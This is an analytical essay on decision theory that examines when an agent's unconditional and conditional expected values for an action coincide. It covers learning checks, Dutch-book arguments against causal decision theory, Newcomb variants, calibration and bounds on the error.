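An agent that stops taking an action also stops collecting data about it, so its records can provide evidence against the independence assumption only for actions it keeps taking. A simple check for those actions is to record the utility the agent expects from action a before it knows whether it will take a, and then compare that estimate with the utility it gets when it does take a.

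### Actions the agent keeps taking

The trading agent with the stale price feed would fail this check fairly soon. It expects to earn 7 per trade on average, but the trades it chooses earn about 0.8 on average. Each trade either earns 10 or loses 20, so it takes about 45 trades (less than six months of daily decisions) for the shortfall to reach three times its standard error.

Demski turns this kind of check into a requirement for learning agents. No one should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactuals, meaning its estimates of what each action would bring. Demski models this requirement on logical induction, which allows mistakes but not ones that an efficient procedure could keep exploiting. In repeated matching pennies, a CDT agent values each side at 1/2 and always receives 0, so anyone could improve its estimates by subtracting 1/2.

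But an agent can't tell from a failed check which estimate to change. In matching pennies, 0 is the right forecast however the agent plays. The trading agent's 7 is the correct value of a rule to trade every day, even though it is wrong as a forecast of the trades the agent picks. An agent that changed the 7 to 0.8 would turn down a good rule. Demski also leaves open whether the equality of the two values is a property of fair problems or a requirement on the agent's design.

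Appel built the check into an agent in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018). The agent has several hypotheses about how its actions affect its environment. Under each one, it predicts the utility of an action fed in from outside, and the utility when the agent itself is in the environment and happens to choose that action. It multiplies the difference by the probability that it will act on the hypothesis, and drops the hypothesis if the product stays away from zero. The motivating case is a game of chicken against an identical agent. A hypothesis that treats the other driver as independent makes driving straight look good, because the other driver sometimes swerves. Both agents therefore drive straight and keep crashing.

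With this filter, the agent's average shortfall relative to acting on the true hypothesis shrinks to zero. The proof requires a finite list of hypotheses, and the true one must be on the list and pass the filter. Appel therefore still assumes that independence holds in the real environment, in a form that ignores actions the agent rarely takes.

### Betting against an agent with two values

An agent whose two values for an action differ can also lose money to someone who knows no more than it does. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Demski's first version, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses the Death in Damascus problem. A man can stay in Damascus or run, and Death has predicted which city he will be in and is waiting there. A CDT agent thinks it is equally likely to stay or run, and gives itself a 50% chance of survival either way.

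A bookie lets a CDT agent add a side bet to its choice. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives, so the agent values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. Immediately after the agent acts, the bookie offers it 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now knows where it has gone, infers that Death is there too, and accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent is certain to lose 0.5. It takes the first bet even though it can foresee all this, because the bookie will make the second offer either way.

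Appel objected in the comments that this works for Death in Damascus but not in general. If an agent would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, going right is terrible news, but in Appel's version the agent would lose only 10 by going right on purpose. To profit from this difference, the bookie has to get the agent to go right. But a bribe large enough to do that makes going right a sensible choice, so going right is no longer a sign of damage and the difference disappears.

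Demski's later version avoids the bribe. In matching pennies, before the agent chooses, the bookie sells it a ticket for 0.20. If the agent plays heads, the ticket pays 0.50 minus whatever the agent wins at the game. If it plays tails, the ticket is void. The agent knows that it wins nothing whenever it plays heads, and it is 50% likely to play heads, so it values the ticket at 0.25 and buys it. While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for 0.10. CDT now values playing heads at 0.50, so the ticket is worth 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 if the agent plays heads, and it is still void if the agent plays tails. The agent therefore sells, losing 0.10 on the two trades.

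Before the choice, the ticket is worth P(A=a) × |E[U(a)] − E[U(a) | A=a]|, which is the size of the covariance between U(a) and the claim that A = a. A bookie can therefore charge at most this much for it. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that gives each option a 50% chance would pay up to $245,000 for a ticket on taking one box. If it gave itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking one box, it would pay at most 98 cents, although E[U(a)] and E[U(a) | A=a] for that action would still differ by about $980,000.

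No observation arrives between the two trades, so CDT can't be defended by saying that the agent has learned something by the time it sells. An agent that can foresee selling the ticket whatever it does also had no reason to buy it. A better defense is that the loss isn't certain if the agent gives heads a positive probability only because it sometimes explores, since the ticket can still pay on rounds when exploration overrides the agent's choice. Demski answers that CDT would still have recommended the losing trades. That makes the argument a criticism of CDT's advice, which is weaker than showing a guaranteed loss.

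Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, need only one decision to show a buyer who follows CDT losing money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At most one box is empty, because the buyer can take at most one, so he must think at least one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. He therefore expects to gain at least $0.50 from that box after paying for it, and CDT tells him to buy. But whichever box he takes has only a 25% chance of being full, so he loses $0.25 on average.

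The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she fills instead of $3. A CDT agent then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show how to make the loss certain. In the $3 version, if the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20, a CDT agent will pay the fee if it foresees what it will do on Tuesday.

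Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a form of CDT that would do neither. On this view, an option is rational only if it looks best at the moment of choice, when the agent already takes its own inclination into account. Leaning toward either box is a reason to prefer the other, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision ends, the buyer picks the full box half the time and makes $0.50 on average, while an EDT agent doesn't buy and makes nothing. If the seller can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution, and Schwarz is sympathetic to the idea that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option. So this defense succeeds if the buyer's final pick is independent of the boxes' contents, but has little to recommend it otherwise.

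### Actions the agent never takes

If an agent is certain not to take an action, no bookie can exploit its beliefs about that action, and no record of results can correct them. This is worse in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, because the setup prevents the agent from ever seeing the relevant result. In the version given by *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the second box contains the million only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full.

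Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* uses a perfect predictor and prizes of $100 and $1,000. The predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent finds both boxes full. Otherwise, the real agent finds the large box empty.

Suppose an agent that uses a logical inductor plays this game repeatedly. It sees a full large box only when it is going to leave the small one, so it never learns what taking both full boxes would bring. The inductor's estimate of that outcome depends on which of its traders started with the most money. If a rich trader bets that taking both would be very bad, the agent takes one box and earns $1,000 every round. If the bet is that it would be very good, the agent is disposed to take both, so it nearly always finds the large box empty and earns $100. Neither agent ever sees a forecast fail. Exploration won't expose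 the error because a perfect predictor foresees the random choices too.

This is a failure of overlap, which researchers also need when they control for a confounder. Among rounds with a full large box, the probability of taking both boxes is zero. More data may help when overlap fails in a survey because the sample is small, but more rounds won't help here because the rules of the game exclude the combination. A statistician could still fit a curve to the data and get an estimate for the missing case, but the shape of the curve would determine that estimate, much as the rich trader determines the agent's.

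Demski argues that the agent has data it isn't using. It can run its own program on the input "both boxes are full" to find out what it would do. It can also look back at the rounds in which its program would have taken both boxes and see that the large box was empty. A hospital researcher has no comparable way to find out what a patient would have done. Demski had not managed to combine these two sources into a working learning method, but they suggest that an agent with access to its own code can sometimes learn about actions it never takes.

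### Tests that can reject but not confirm

Economists' formal tests for instruments have a similar limit. The Sargan–Hansen test, which Denis Sargan introduced in 1958 and Lars Peter Hansen generalized in 1982, applies when a researcher has more instruments than necessary. Each instrument yields its own estimate of the effect. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one instrument is invalid or the effect varies between the people the different instruments influence.

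An agent could try this in Newcomb's problem by using two random number generators to choose on different days. Suppose the predictor, again 99% accurate, can foresee the first generator's output but not the second's. Taking both boxes then appears to cost $979,000 on days when the agent uses the first generator, and to gain $1,000 on days when it uses the second. Because these estimates disagree, the test rejects the assumption, but it doesn't show which generator the predictor foresees. If the predictor foresees both, the estimates agree and the assumption passes the test even though it is false.

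In 2015 Toru Kitagawa published a test that works with a single instrument. In the flu experiment, if the letters are a valid instrument and never discourage anyone from getting the vaccine, they can only increase the number of vaccinated patients. The share of patients who are both vaccinated and later in hospital therefore can't be lower with letters than without. In the data it is lower, which is why the implied hospital rate for vaccinated compliers came out slightly negative, but the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points and could easily be chance. Kitagawa also proved that any data satisfying all such inequalities could have come from a valid instrument, though they could also have come from an invalid one.

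The agent therefore has to rely largely on judgment. Ellis and Spiegler (2024), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, describe how researchers handle assumptions that data often can't refute. They ask whether the assumption is plausible enough, and if it is, they interpret their results as though it were exactly true. In the model, a research community's long-run beliefs can depend on its early history if it keeps doing this. The two agents with transparent boxes have a more extreme version of the same problem, since they face identical games and differ only in their initial traders.

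### Calibration

Another check compares an agent's beliefs with facts about the agent itself. *Coherent Care* defines decision problems in a way that lets us put a particular decision procedure into a problem and calculate what happens. If the probabilities the problem gives the agent match those that result, Demski calls the problem calibrated for that agent. If they don't match, the problem gave the agent inaccurate probabilities, and it seems unfair to blame the agent for a bad choice.

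The smoking lesion fails this check for a CDT agent. In the earlier version, a smoker has the lesion with probability 0.8, which makes smoking worth −70. But a CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so only half of the smokers among such agents have it, and smoking is worth −40. The 80% figure comes from a population that decides differently, so an agent that knows it follows CDT shouldn't apply it to itself.

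Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explicitly separates the two sets of probabilities. Each agent has a variable M containing its model of the world, which may differ from the true population distribution. Sjölander then evaluates a decision theory by imagining that everyone follows it. If everyone followed CDT in the lesion case, everyone would smoke, so smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion.

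Calibration does not make the independence assumption valid in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent chooses by flipping a coin, and the predictor foresees the result with 99% accuracy. Even if the agent's beliefs are exactly right about agents like itself, its expected value for taking one box still differs by $490,000 depending on whether it treats the prediction as independent of its choice. Calibration can reveal that a correlation was taken from other people's behavior, but it does not remove one that comes from a prediction of this particular agent.

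*Coherent Care* gives two definitions of calibration, which have different consequences for transparent boxes. The first, observation calibration, requires the agent's beliefs after an observation to equal the true probabilities given that observation. It sets no requirement for observations that never really occur, so the predictor may ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box even if no real full box ever appears. The second, subjective-state calibration, requires a belief to be accurate across every occasion when the agent holds it, including those inside a simulation. A simulated agent therefore can't be certain that the box is full. It may believe only that the box appears full, and must assign some probability to being in the simulation.

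Lewis objected to the tickle defense on the grounds that a decision theory should also advise agents with poor self-knowledge. This objection counts against calibration too. Demski replies that it makes sense if the theory's purpose is to give advice, but that a designer has no reason to deliberately build an agent with poor self-knowledge. Agents that can't introspect can also learn about themselves by watching their own behavior, and Demski thinks this is enough for the tickle defense.

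Demski admits that agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances and that Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee they will become calibrated, so a more realistic theory would replace calibration with guarantees about learning. Demski also acknowledges that calibration is awkward for EDT, because a calibrated agent gives probability zero to actions it won't take and then can't evaluate them. Demski suggests three solutions. The agent could refuse to choose any action to which it assigns probability zero, it could have a "trembling hand" that gives every action a small probability, or actions could be exempt from the calibration requirement. The first would let whoever sets the problem force the agent into any action by declaring the others impossible.

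### How large the error can be

Since no test can establish that the two values are equal, it is useful to know how far apart they could be. By the covariance identity, the gap between them is the covariance of U(a) with 1{A=a}, divided by p, the probability that the agent takes a. A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. The indicator 1{A=a} has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so dividing by p gives

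|E[U(a) | A=a] − E[U(a)]| ≤ sd(U(a)) × √((1−p)/p).

Here sd(U(a)) measures the agent's own uncertainty about what a would bring. The table shows the bound when this is 0.1.

| Probability of taking a | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 |

If utility runs from 0 to 1, the bound in the last row rules out almost nothing. The agent can therefore rely fairly safely on the assumption for an action it is nearly sure to take, but not for rare actions, for which it also has the least data. This complicates tiling proofs, which depend on the values of rare actions.

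The bound can't be improved without more information, because matching pennies reaches it, with a standard deviation of 1/2, p = 1/2, and a gap of 1/2. The exact gap is the bound times the correlation between U(a) and the indicator. In Newcomb's problem with an undecided agent, that correlation is 0.98. An agent with reason to believe the correlation was at most 0.05 in absolute value could bring the last row of the table down to about 0.05.

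Now suppose the gap is at most γ for every action. Let a be the action with the highest unconditional value and b the one with the highest conditional value. Then

E[U(b) | A=b] ≤ E[U(b)] + γ ≤ E[U(a)] + γ ≤ E[U(a) | A=a] + 2γ.

An agent that ranks actions by the wrong quantity therefore loses at most 2γ, and the same bound holds if the two quantities swap roles. In Newcomb's problem, the gap is $490,000 for each action, so the limit is $980,000. An agent that takes both boxes comes close to it, losing $979,000 as measured by conditional value.

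If the best action leads every other by more than 2γ, it ranks first on both quantities, and the agent doesn't need to know which one is right. In the lesion case with an agent that knew its own strategy to within one part in twenty, γ was 2.5 and smoking led by 10. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes leads by only $1,000, so γ would have to be below $500. For an undecided agent, the predictor would have to be right less than 50.05% of the time.

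Appel's proof is slightly more robust to failures of the independence assumption, because only one step uses it. If that step is off by γ and the others hold, a rival can look better than the maximizer by at most γ.

In 2012, Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed a similar approach to doubtful instruments, which they called "plausibly exogenous". The researcher specifies a range for the instrument's direct effect on the outcome, rather than assuming it is zero, and reports how the conclusion changes across that range. If the flu letters directly lowered hospital visits by anywhere from 0 to 1 percentage point, the estimated benefit of the vaccine for compliers would lie between 4.1 and 12.5 points, before allowing for sampling error. The range has to come from medical knowledge, because the data can't supply it. An agent likewise has to get γ from what it knows about its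 environment, such as whether anything is predicting it, how accurately, and how much money depends on the prediction.

### Choosing a response

If γ is too large to ignore, the agent has to change either how it values actions or what it claims about itself. The table compares three ways of choosing for agents that don't randomize and take what they see at face value.

| Average result | Condition on the act (EDT) | Hold the prediction fixed (CDT) | Choose a policy in advance (UDT) |
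|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $100 | $100 | $1,000 |
| XOR Blackmail | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's two boxes | $0 | −$0.25 | $0 |

The smallest change is to condition on the act, so that the agent uses E[U(a) | A=a], which it can check against its own records. This also protects the agent from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. But conditional values are undefined or unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes, and they can reflect a correlation that its choice doesn't control, as with the termites in XOR Blackmail. Switching to conditional values isn't enough for Appel's proof, which must still specify what happens when a rival takes the action.

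An agent that knows it is being predicted can model the prediction as a result of how it decides. In the transparent game, it can consider that it may be the simulated agent. If it is, leaving the small box means the real agent earns $1,000 instead of $100, assuming the real agent does the same. If it isn't, leaving the small box costs $100. An agent that cares about the real winnings should therefore leave the small box if it thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being the simulated agent. This uses causal reasoning well, but the agent has to know that the predictor exists and how it works.

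In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski hoped this idea would unify the three theories, because an agent that reasons suitably about which copy it might be can often reproduce UDT's choices. In a note now at the top of the post, Demski no longer endorses the "particular direction" it advocates but stands by most of its observations. In another correction, Demski says the equation in the title is wrong because the theories differ in how well they coordinate an agent's separate choices.

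A commenter illustrates this with a forgetful driver who passes two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who expects to leave at every exit believes that the exit ahead must be the first, and that after driving past it he would leave at the second and get 0. So he leaves and gets 1, although a policy of always driving on would have gotten him 2.

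**Choosing policies from prior beliefs.** UDT does best in every row of the table, and *Coherent Care* argues that it is optimal for any problem that meets the first definition of calibration. But UDT starts from prior beliefs that the agent has to bring, since the problem doesn't supply them. Demski considers this a real drawback because it is unclear what those beliefs should include, for instance which mathematical truths. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, though CDT also needs causal information.

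Some philosophers want to judge plans without giving up CDT. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, proposes a version that removes the mismatch between how causal decision theorists usually value present acts and future ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a plan-based theory has to specify when the agent makes its plan. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor studies the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan it would have made at its first decision, it takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, it would have taken both, because its first decision would have come after the predictor studied it.

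One version of CDT keeps several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. It refuses the seller's boxes because each might well be empty, so the seller can't profit from it. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it earns no more there than standard CDT.

The last response is to leave the agent unchanged and **restrict the theorem to fair environments**. Tiling proofs need some restriction of this kind anyway, as Demski and colleagues argued. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar defense of CDT, that problems with predictors are outside its scope. They reply that we would still want a theory for predictable agents such as computer programs. The restriction is easiest to defend when the theorem states it as a bound on γ that can be checked against a particular environment. An agent whose source code is available to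 others would have trouble meeting a small bound, since anyone with the code and enough computing power can run a copy to predict its actions.
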